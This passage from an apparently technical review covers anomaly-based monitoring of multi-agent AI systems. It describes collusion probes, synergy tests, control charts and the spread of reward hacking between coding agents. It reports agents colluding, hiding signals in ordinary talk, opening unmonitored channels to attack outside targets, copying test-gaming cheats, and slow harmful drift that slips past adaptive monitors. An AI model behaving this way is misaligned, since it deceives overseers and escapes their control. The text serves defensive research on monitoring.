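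Fisch and colleagues used MVCAPA to find stretches of DNA that some people have more or fewer copies of than usual. Chromosome 16 had seven known variations, and MVCAPA found five of them in all three data sets. PASS, a rival method based on higher criticism, found three in all three sets, but in one set it also found two that MVCAPA missed. MVCAPA did better when it allowed the shift to start and end at slightly different points in each person. Monitoring AI agents might require the same allowance, since a bad message may take several steps to reach every agent.

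MVCAPA would not detect the two disagreeing sensors if their averages stayed normal, because it looks for shifts in the mean. It also assumes that the noise in each series is independent. Agents that share a model may violate this assumption, which would cause false alarms for the same reason that correlation weakens pooled tests.

### Coordination, collusion and common causes

The usual worry with machines is that components stop working together, but with AI agents it is often that they work together too well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a list of research the foundation would like to fund, includes the detection of "undesirable or unanticipated coordination between agents". Coordination is undesirable when agents adjust their actions to one another in a way that leads to an outcome the operator does not want.

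Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, define collusion more narrowly. A group of two or more agents colludes if:

- its members have communicated, directly or through other agents;
- each of them takes an action that the operator considers harmful;
- they would not have done so without the communication.

Rose and colleagues give a recent example from an OpenAI test, in which agents confined to isolated environments used a flaw in a package manager to open unmonitored channels. The agents then coordinated attacks on outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

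Rose and colleagues drop the third condition in their experiments because checking it requires rerunning events without the communication. They require only that communication and harmful action occur together, which makes it harder to distinguish collusion from the effects of a common cause, such as a shared model, prompt or task that leads agents to act alike.

Suppose two agents review the same code changes, half of them simple and half complex. Each agent approves 90% of the simple changes and 10% of the complex ones, so each approves half overall. If their decisions were independent, both would approve the same change 25% of the time. Instead, both approve 41% of the changes, a correlation of 0.64, although neither agent affects the other. Among simple changes, both approve 81%, which is 0.9 × 0.9. The dependence disappears once the analyst compares changes of the same difficulty.

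This works only for causes the analyst knows about. If both reviewers run on the same model, for example, there may be no list of the security flaws that the model overlooks.

### Riedl's test for coordination

Riedl (2025) asks in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents play a guessing game in which each chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

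In this game, agents have a problem if they all use the same strategy. If all ten always choose the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so it can never reach 183 and will go back and forth between 180 and 190. To succeed, some agents have to choose higher numbers than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. "Plain" agents received only the game's instructions. "Persona" agents also received a name, job and personality. The third condition added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess.

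#### Measuring synergy

The test uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Information is synergistic if several sources provide it only in combination. Suppose two switches are set independently, each equally likely to be up or down, and a lamp is on exactly when their positions differ. Knowing one switch's position reveals nothing about the lamp, but knowing both reveals whether it is on. Information is redundant if each source provides it separately, as when two switches always move together and the position of either is enough to tell whether the lamp is on.

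Riedl's "practical criterion" is

I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),

where V_t is the group's total error in round t and X_{k,t} is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. A positive value means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their information is added up. The sum counts redundant information once for every agent, so the criterion can be negative even when there is synergy.

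Two other measures address this problem. The first estimates, for each pair of agents, how much of the information about their next guesses is synergistic. The second, I₃, is the information that three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error. Because the games are short, Riedl reduced every value to "high" or "low" before calculating these measures.

Estimates from such short games can be positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with estimates from shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any stable roles, and shuffling blocks of rounds breaks the connection between one round and the next.

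The agents' shared feedback may be a common cause. If the total is too high, every agent may lower its guess, and the group's error then predicts its next error even if no agent considers the others. Shuffling the rounds does not rule this out, because it removes the effect of the feedback along with any coordination. Riedl therefore also removed time trends and the predictions of a baseline model without synergy between agents, and reports that the main results remained.

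#### Results

The table gives the p-values for whether each measure was above zero across the groups, after correction for bias.

| Condition | Practical criterion | Information from three agents (I₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 |
| Persona | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.85 |
| Persona, considering others | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two measures give almost opposite results. Riedl interprets this to mean that plain groups had synergy but were not aligned on the goal, while agents told to consider the others aligned their guesses and took on more distinct roles. Alignment creates redundancy, which lowers the value of the practical criterion. An operator who used only one measure could therefore misjudge which groups were coordinating.

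The test is also too weak to use as an alarm for a single team. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining the p-values from all the groups gave a highly significant result, so many groups must have had fairly low p-values that did not reach 0.05. A company would need records of many similar teams to find the same effect.

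More coordination did not clearly mean better performance. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), this illustrates that coordination requires a balance between alignment and different roles.

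Three other large models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. Coordinating was the agents' task in every case, so an operator would want a good team to score high on these measures, and a high score is no evidence of collusion.

### Detecting collusion from activations

Rose and colleagues look for collusion in the agents' activations. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The probe gives each agent a score,

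sⱼ = zⱼ · d,

where zⱼ is the agent's standardised activations and d is the direction that best separates the two classes. They then combine the scores or activations of four agents in five ways:

- **Peak Suspicion** is the highest score.
- **Deception Split** is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- **The Asymmetry Probe** is a classifier that uses the mean, variance and range of the scores as well as the Deception Split.
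- **Sorted Concatenation** puts the agents' activations in order of their scores and trains a classifier on the combined list.
- **Activation Alignment** is the average cosine similarity between the agents' activations.

If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2, the Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and the Deception Split is 2.0. If a sensitive topic raised every agent's score to 2, the Peak Suspicion would be 2, but the Deception Split would be 0. As with team averages, the subtraction does not help if only some agents share the cause, such as an instruction that only two received.

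#### Three sets of tests

The training data, called Core, consist of 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a decision. Each scenario has one version in which two agents have a private channel and instructions to steer the vote secretly, and another in which all four are honest. Rose and colleagues tested the probes on scenarios from subject areas left out of the training data.

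Two more sets tested whether the probes work on unfamiliar tasks. The Transfer set has 36 scenarios on subjects such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, each in one version with collusion and one without. In the Stego set, one agent counts cards at blackjack and signals the count to a partner through ordinary-sounding table talk.

Rose and colleagues took precautions against probes that only detect differences in the prompts. They varied the names, subjects and styles of instruction, and gave all the agents identical user prompts in the final round of Transfer and Stego. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it did no better than chance. However, the activations came from a context that included each agent's own system prompt, and only the colluders had instructions to collude.

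#### Results on instructed and emergent collusion

All four models that Rose and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 1.00 on Core, and the best method for each reached at least 0.99 on Stego. Claude Sonnet, used as a text monitor, did much worse on Stego, catching only 11 of 20 cases even when given examples of collusion.

The table shows the AUC on harder tests. The last column is for collusion that arose without instructions.

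| Method | Transfer, Qwen3-32B | Transfer, Llama 3.1 70B | Emergent, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The averages for Transfer don't show some failures. When agents sabotaged a software release process, Peak Suspicion had an AUC of only 0.32 on Qwen3-32B. The best method on Llama found 38% of the collusion in Transfer at a false positive rate of 1%. The 38% is a rough figure because, with at most 36 honest runs, a 1% rate allows no false alarms.

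Activation Alignment comes closest of the five to directly measuring dependence between agents. It separated the Stego runs perfectly but was useless on Transfer with Qwen3-32B. Collusion evidently does not always change how similar agents' activations are.

In the test of emergent collusion, two agents reviewed each other's work, but a limit on message length kept them from sending enough information for a proper check. Some agents approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds, and only two of the 229 rounds labelled as collusive contained explicit reasoning about collusion. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may have just shown poor judgement. They also labelled a round as collusive if even one agent colluded, which is looser than their own definition. The poor results may therefore reflect the labels as well as the probes.

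### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

In Rose and colleagues' main experiments, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, which is a shared cause of the colluders' behaviour. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it.

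Mohsin and Rahman used the same 50 committee scenarios, with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, and ran 1,000 attempts at collusion. The refusers received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus one sentence saying they had decided not to take part. Other groups of agents coordinated in a private channel for an honest purpose. Mohsin and Rahman scored the monitors before the vote because, afterwards, a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.99 without using activations.

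A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUC of 0.46, about the same as guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's version of AcMAS flagged 88% of the colluders, but also 85% of the refusers and 76% of the honest coordinators. It flagged only 19% of agents given no special instruction.

#### A probe trained on refusers

A new probe, trained on data that included refusers and honest coordinators, scored well, but mostly by responding to the instruction or to the added sentence about refusing. It caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false positive rate of 1%, and its AUC for colluders against refusers was 1.00. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUC fell to 0.61. On a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

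Some colluders received the instruction but did not make a private deal or vote for the target. The probe still raised an alarm in 59% of these cases, compared with 90% when the colluders acted on it.

The probe also seemed very good at identifying the members of a group. Mohsin and Rahman combined it with a scan statistic that compares the average score of each possible subset of agents with that of the rest. This method identified exactly the right agents without being given the number that were colluding. However, the agents with the instruction had the highest scores, and a live version of the alarm usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived, which makes the result less impressive.

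#### Evidence of a decision

To separate the decision from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the same prompt and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained to tell colluders from refusers cannot use the instruction, because both groups had it. The probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.93, or 0.73 after the instruction was removed, so activations contain some information about the decision itself.

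The best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%, which is not yet enough for a practical monitor, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly, apparently because the probe detected private agreement more than bad intentions.

Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without instructions in the prompt. The probe trained on refusers separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest coordination with an AUC of 0.995, so it does not respond only to instructions. But its original threshold worked poorly on the fine-tuned agents, raising false alarms on 21% of the runs with honest ones. The probe may also have detected traces of the colluders' writing style, since the two groups learned from different replies.

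### What excess dependence can show

Dependence above the baseline is a reason to look for its cause, but the studies give little evidence that it is a sign of collusion. Riedl's best-coordinated agents were following instructions, and two of the detectors in Mohsin and Rahman's study did not clearly separate honest coordinators from colluders.

A baseline of similar teams would again help, and it should include some that communicate privately for good reasons. If the detector is meant to catch instructed collusion, the baseline also needs examples of agents that were told to collude and refused. Including these agents matters less if the operator only wants to know whether an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input, because an alarm on an agent that refused would still reveal that someone sent the instruction.

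A more direct control is to repeat the task without the communication, a condition that Rose and colleagues dropped. If the two code reviewers still both approve 41% of changes after the operator blocks their private channel, the channel does not explain their agreement. The operator would need about 360 reviews with the channel and another 360 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 41% to 31% at the 5% significance level. Rose and colleagues say that such reruns are possible in their committee scenarios and plan to do them.

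Blocking the channel would not stop agents from coordinating without messages. Riedl's agents could only guess what the others would do, but those told to think about one another still aligned their guesses. Copies of the same model might be especially good at this, because each could predict the others from what it would do itself.

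## What counts as normal when agents learn and copy one another

A baseline of similar teams is useful only if those teams remain a good guide to normal behaviour and most of their agents behaved well. Most detectors likewise depend on normal behaviour being stable and abnormal behaviour being rare. But normal behaviour can change when agents learn from their surroundings, and abnormal behaviour can become common when they copy one another.

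### Control charts

Factories have used control charts to monitor production since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart invented them at Bell Labs. A Shewhart chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside the limits

μ ± k × σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measurement over a reference window of past data, and the analyst chooses k. If the process is stable and Gaussian, k = 3 gives a false alarm at 0.27% of points, or about one in 370, as *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates. The rate is higher when the analyst has to estimate μ and σ from limited data. According to a formula in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), it is 0.31% with a window of 200 points and 1.9% with a window of 10.

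The reference window can be fixed or adaptive. Suppose a company's agents exchange an average of 400 messages a day over 30 days, with a standard deviation of 20. With k = 3, the limits are 340 and 460. The daily average then rises by two messages each day because the agents have more work. After 30 days of this growth it reaches 460, and a chart with fixed limits raises an alarm on about half the days, although nothing is wrong.

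An adaptive chart recalculates its limits each day from the previous 30 days. Its mean lags about 31 messages behind the current average, but its upper limit is about 80 messages above that mean, so it raises a false alarm on only about 1% of days. It would raise alarms just as rarely if the growth came from agents sending one another needless replies.

### Reducing a group of agents to one number

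A chart needs something to plot. Helm and colleagues get a single number for a whole group of agents in four steps:

1. Put the same reference questions to every agent at every time step, and convert the answers into embeddings. If an agent's answers vary, ask each question several times and average the embeddings.
2. Measure how much the answers differ between every pair of agents and times.
3. Place each agent at each time on a map, so that the distances on the map match the measured differences as closely as possible.
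4. Compare the agents' positions at each time step with their positions at every other step, and use these differences to place the time steps on a second map.

The distance in the second step is

D = ‖X − X′‖ / M,

where M is the number of questions and X and X′ are the two tables of embeddings. For example, if an agent changes 10 of its 50 answers and each new embedding is at a distance of 1 from the old one, D is √10 / 50, or 0.063. If it changes all 50, D is 0.141.

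The second map shows the path of the system over time. In the experiments this map had only one dimension, so the path was a series of single numbers. Similar numbers indicate similar states of the system, but a number has no meaning on its own.

The method needs no access to a model's internals, but the operator must be able to question every agent. It also measures agents' answers rather than their actions, and an alarm does not identify the agent responsible. Helm and colleagues fitted both maps after each simulation had ended, so later data could affect earlier positions. A live monitor would have to fit the maps to data from an initial period and then keep them fixed, and any agent that misbehaved during that period would distort them.

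### Fixed and adaptive limits in a simulation

Helm and colleagues tested the charts on five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. Forty questions had fixed answers, and 10, such as "What is the weather today?", had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a database of answers to eight fixed questions and two changing ones, with no overlap between agents. At every step, each agent chose another at random and asked it five questions, favouring those it had not asked recently. An agent received new answers directly only for its own two changing questions, and had to learn the other answers from other agents.

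Agents that kept the first answer they learned fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which matches the share of those questions that each agent received updates for. Agents that favoured recent memory entries, by adding e^(−0.05 × age) to each entry's relevance score, did much better. Both kinds answered the fixed questions almost perfectly. But the system of agents that kept their first answers settled into one state, while the system of agents that favoured recent entries kept changing.

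The researchers then applied both kinds of chart to the learning agents. They set the fixed chart's limits using steps 100 to 300. Later values repeatedly fell below the lower limit, although the agents were only keeping up with new answers. The adaptive chart's limits were based on the previous 200 steps, and the values mostly stayed within them.

To test the charts on harmful change, the researchers made one agent start giving false answers. When the agent changed abruptly, the system's values jumped outside the adaptive limits and stayed there for several steps. When it changed gradually, the limits moved with the values and the charts raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy then fell slowly, but ended lower than after the abrupt change.

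All the results so far used GPT-4o mini. Each chart shows one run, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't give an error rate. To estimate how often alarms occurred, Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each condition with a simple program in place of the language model. The program returned a stored answer if it found one and "I don't know" otherwise. When it retrieved a false answer, it repeated it 80% of the time, to match the real model's approximate rate. Gradual change raised fewer alarms than abrupt change at every setting. With limits of five standard deviations, gradual change looked almost the same as no harmful change.

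The stand-in also produced all the results for larger systems, with up to 100,000 agents. In some of these, false answers reached more than half of the other agents while the alarm rate was no higher than in clean runs. Real agents might question a strange answer more or less often than the stand-in did, so these results are better evidence about the chart than about how easily false answers spread in practice.

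### The trade-off between learning and security

The adaptive chart fails because harmful behaviour eventually becomes part of its baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that a lasting shift in the average stops affecting the alarm rate once the whole reference window comes from after the shift. The alarms can stop much sooner. Suppose the level jumps by four standard deviations. Once nine of the 200 values in the window come from after the jump, the new level is within the three-standard-deviation limits, mainly because the values after the jump have widened them. An operator who ignores the first few alarms may not get any more. Freezing the window until someone has explained the alarm would solve this for abrupt changes, but a gradual change may never trigger an alarm.

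A method called CUSUM seems better suited to gradual change, because it adds up small deviations over time until their total crosses a threshold. But the deviations must be measured from some reference. A reference based on recent data adapts to the change as before, while a fixed one causes false alarms because deviations from legitimate learning add up too. Helm and colleagues suggest that running CUSUM together with a Shewhart chart may catch some changes that either would miss alone.

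A fixed baseline therefore flags legitimate learning, while an adaptive one accepts harmful change if it is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary. They have proved only that fixed charts have the first problem and adaptive charts the second. The proof for adaptive charts assumes that normal values are independent and follow the same distribution at all times, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation.

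Detectors described earlier have the same problem. LumiMAS raised so many false alarms after the agents it monitored got a new tool because its baseline was fixed. AcMAS updates its prototype, which helps it follow a changing conversation but could also lead it to treat small harmful changes as normal.

The conjecture is most convincing for monitors that measure only how much behaviour has changed. A monitor that also has information about which changes are legitimate can do better. In the simulation, for example, an operator could grade the 40 fixed questions against an answer key and let the other 10 vary. Once the agents had learned the fixed answers, even a slow rise in errors would eventually show up, and ordinary learning would not set off alarms. Harm confined to the changing questions would still be hard to detect without an independent source of correct answers.

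### Bulk anomalies

In 2009, Chandola and colleagues pointed out an exception to the premise that anomalies are rare. A computer worm, which spreads by copying itself, can produce more traffic than all the normal activity on a network. They call the search for such common anomalies "bulk anomaly detection". Unsupervised methods are unsuitable for this because they treat the majority as normal. Supervised and semisupervised methods can still work because their training data include normal traffic without the worm.

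Behaviour can spread between AI agents too, because agents read and reuse one another's work. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded.

### How cheating spreads between coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they made that test pass, for instance by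 writing code that returned the wrong answer.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
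| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

Vaid attributes the 33% to a single sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents shown this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not shown the sentence. The first agents to cheat therefore had no example to copy, but the sentence had encouraged them.

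The contrast between 4% and 94% somewhat exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because records with only honest work came from teams that had so far resisted cheating, perhaps because their problems made it difficult. When Vaid planted the records instead, adding one accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

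Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label increases copying because agents may take it as permission, and that many agents copy even a rejected cheat because the record shows them a method that works.

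Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found large differences between models. They trained small open-weight models that learned to cheat, then showed those models' code to other agents as examples. After seeing ten submissions from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, but GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. The same company may therefore have the best-behaved model in one experiment and one of the worst in another. On difficult tasks, some groups went on cheating after the original cheater had left, but on the full set of tasks, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats.

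### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the submissions had an "accepted" label. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

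Much of the initial 11% must have had a source other than copying, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that were not planted. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest colleagues fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing correct code from six teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. The spread also depended on the task. None of the 3,055 submissions from networks working on a second problem, about a third of the total, was a cheat.

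Warnings reduced cheating, especially early ones. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

These experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat can cause cheating, because Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat.

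### What a comparison with peers would find

A detector might compare each agent with the rest of its group by recording 1 if the agent's code treats particular test inputs differently and 0 if it does not. The detector isn't told which value indicates cheating. If a share p of the agents cheat, a cheater is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the group's mean, and an honest agent is √(p/(1 − p)). The table gives these distances for several of Vaid's rates.

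| Share that cheat | Distance of a cheater | Distance of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (for comparison) | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 7% (working alone) | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 11% (network, first round) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% (network, three rounds later) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 94% (after an accepted cheat) | 0.3 | 4.0 |

With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the detector stops flagging cheaters when they make up 10% of the group. When they make up more than 90%, it flags the honest agents instead. A threshold based on the median, like SAIGuard's, would be distorted less by a large minority of cheaters but would also fail once they were the majority.

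Comparing agents only with their neighbours in a graph may be worse. Cheaters in Vaid's networks tended to be next to other cheaters, so a method such as TAM, which looks for nodes that differ from their neighbours, could miss them even while they were uncommon in the network as a whole.

The agents that stand out may be those trying to report a problem, like the ones in Paglieri and colleagues' *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026). According to Vaid, these agents reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. An alarm on one of them would be useful if a person then read its messages and learned of the cheating. A system that automatically cut off unusual agents, as several graph detectors do, would block the warning.

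### The swarm incidents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show how much an agent's apparent normality depends on which peers it is compared with. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety lab Redwood Research later studied the agents' messages and logs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board were taking part.

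If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of agents joined the attack. By the formula above, each participant would have been at least 5.2 standard deviations from the mean of the whole test. Among the 1,200 agents on the board, 58% joined, so each participant was 0.8 standard deviations from that group's mean.

A careful analyst might well have chosen the narrower group, because contextual detection compares each case with others in similar circumstances, and many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. That choice would have made the attack look more normal. The numbers are approximate, because METR's data left out a small part of the activity and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long logs.

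Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses this attack and two other cases:

- During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.
- A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out.

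In the GTG-1002 case, every agent in the hackers' system was working on the campaign, so there was no honest majority to compare them with. Anthropic could only have found the campaign unusual by comparing it with other customers' work or with an independent standard.

Anderson reports that one of the OpenAI agents reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat and may have used the example of others to justify what they were doing anyway, so he does not conclude that the group corrupted well-behaved agents. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat, so a prior inclination to cheat cannot explain the differences between conditions.

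Misbehaviour can also become common without passing from agent to agent. Anderson gives the example of a feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, that makes many agents misbehave at once. A detector that compares the agents with one another would find no outlier, even at the start. He recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents, preferably one from a different family, so that the same feature is less likely to affect both. It is uncertain how serious the danger is. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate.

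### Baselines from outside the group

One option is to compare a team with agents its members could not have influenced. Vaid's agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. If each member of a team of 16 independently cheated at that rate, only about 0.4% of teams would have five or more cheaters. A team with 15 cheaters would therefore stand out from other teams, even though none of the cheaters would stand out within it.

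The outside group used as a baseline has to be chosen carefully. Single agents that were told passing code is accepted cheated 44% of the time, so a team in which half the agents cheated would look normal next to them. Past experience also matters. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. New agents are therefore a safer baseline than agents that have already worked in a team.

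An outside baseline also brings back the problem of stability. Teams legitimately divide up tasks, send messages and reuse code, and a detector trained on agents working alone might flag all of this. A baseline of supervised teams would cause fewer false alarms, but someone would have to check that those teams were not cheating and replace the baseline as legitimate practices changed.

### Explicit rules

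Another option is to check agents against written rules, which stay the same however many agents break them. Vaid had to do this to count the cheats. A program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then read all of those and a random 10% of the rest, applying a written definition of cheating without knowing which experimental condition each submission came from. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were correct in the next six experiments. Vaid also knew which test was faulty. Companies seldom know this, though they could plant a few impossible tests.

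Rules can only cover forms of cheating that someone has thought of. Hu and colleagues checked programs with a strict evaluator that ran each one separately from the usual testing software. This blocked the three known tricks for manipulating that software, but some programs still passed because they contained the expected test answers. Hidden tests with new inputs would catch many of these programs. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system labels any work as accepted, which would also keep most cheats from getting the label that encourages copying.

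In the OpenAI test, agents were not supposed to communicate at all. The first exchange between two agents broke this rule, days before most of the agents on the board had joined the attack. To enforce the rule, a monitor would have had to recognise that agents were using names in a shared software store as messages. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for these tests.

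## How useful an alarm is in practice

A detector can find anomalies reliably and still be of little use to the people who receive its alarms. The case for monitoring AI agents by looking for anomalies depends on three premises:

- Harmful behaviour looks unusual, and unusual behaviour is harmful often enough to be worth investigating.
- The alarms are few enough for someone to check.
- Someone holds the records needed to compare the agents.

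### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

An anomaly alarm can flag harmless behaviour and miss harmful behaviour. An agent that rewrites an entire code library overnight is unusual, but perhaps only because nobody had asked for it before. Another agent might approve a dangerous change in the same way it approves safe ones. In Forrest and colleagues' data on system calls, an accidental mail loop looked more abnormal than one of the successful attacks. Misbehaviour can also be too common to stand out, as it was in Vaid's experiments.

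An anomaly detector might detect that several sellers' agents have raised their prices together, but it could not determine the cause. The agents may be colluding, or a supplier may have raised everyone's costs. They may even collude without communicating. Reid and colleagues describe this as tacit collusion, in which each agent learns from watching the others' prices that undercutting them doesn't pay. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

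Computer security has struggled with this problem for a long time. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators hardly used anomaly detection although researchers had studied it extensively. Operators mostly relied on detectors that look for signatures of known attacks. Machine learning was already successful at recommending products and filtering spam, so Sommer and Paxson looked for what makes intrusion detection different. They gave five reasons:

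- Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from plenty of spam as well as plenty of legitimate mail.
- Errors are expensive. A bad book recommendation costs almost nothing, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.
- There is a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what an operator needs to know.
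- Normal network traffic varies enormously, especially over short periods.
- Sound evaluation is difficult, partly because network traffic contains private information and few organisations publish it.

Because of the semantic gap, the operator still has to find out whether an attack, a fault or new software caused the alarm. The answer can also depend on local rules, since heavy file sharing may be forbidden at a bank but routine at a university.

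This gap is probably narrower for AI agents than for network traffic. An agent's log usually contains its instructions and messages in ordinary language, so an investigator can often read what the agent was trying to do. But the variety of normal behaviour may be a bigger problem for agents, because a general-purpose agent can receive almost any task.

### Explanations, rules and narrower targets

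One reply to Sommer and Paxson is to attach an explanation to each alarm. Some detectors described earlier do this, for example by highlighting suspicious words or identifying the sensor that was hardest to predict. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and summarise agents' logs, and a standard form for handing over work that records the sender, the recipient and the purpose. Both help an investigator reconstruct what happened. But even with an explanation of why a score is high, the investigator still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the behaviour.

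Summaries can also hide important details. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, give the example of an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly. The report is a response by Crew Scaler, a small group, to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. It adds that when one agent triggers another, each agent's screen may show only its own tools, so nobody sees the whole sequence.

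Written rules are another way to make alarms useful. An alarm from a rule such as "no agent may send customer files to an outside address" has a clear meaning, and the operator knows what to do about it. However, someone has to think of the rule in advance.

Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers choose a particular kind of attack and be able to explain why the chosen features would reveal it. Reid and colleagues' proposal for online marketplaces is similarly specific. The marketplace would watch for synchronised price changes and for bids that reinforce one another, and would pause trading if it found them. Such an alarm has only a few plausible causes, so it is much easier to investigate than a general anomaly score. The detector will miss everything else, so it is better as an addition to a general detector than as a replacement.

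### The base-rate problem

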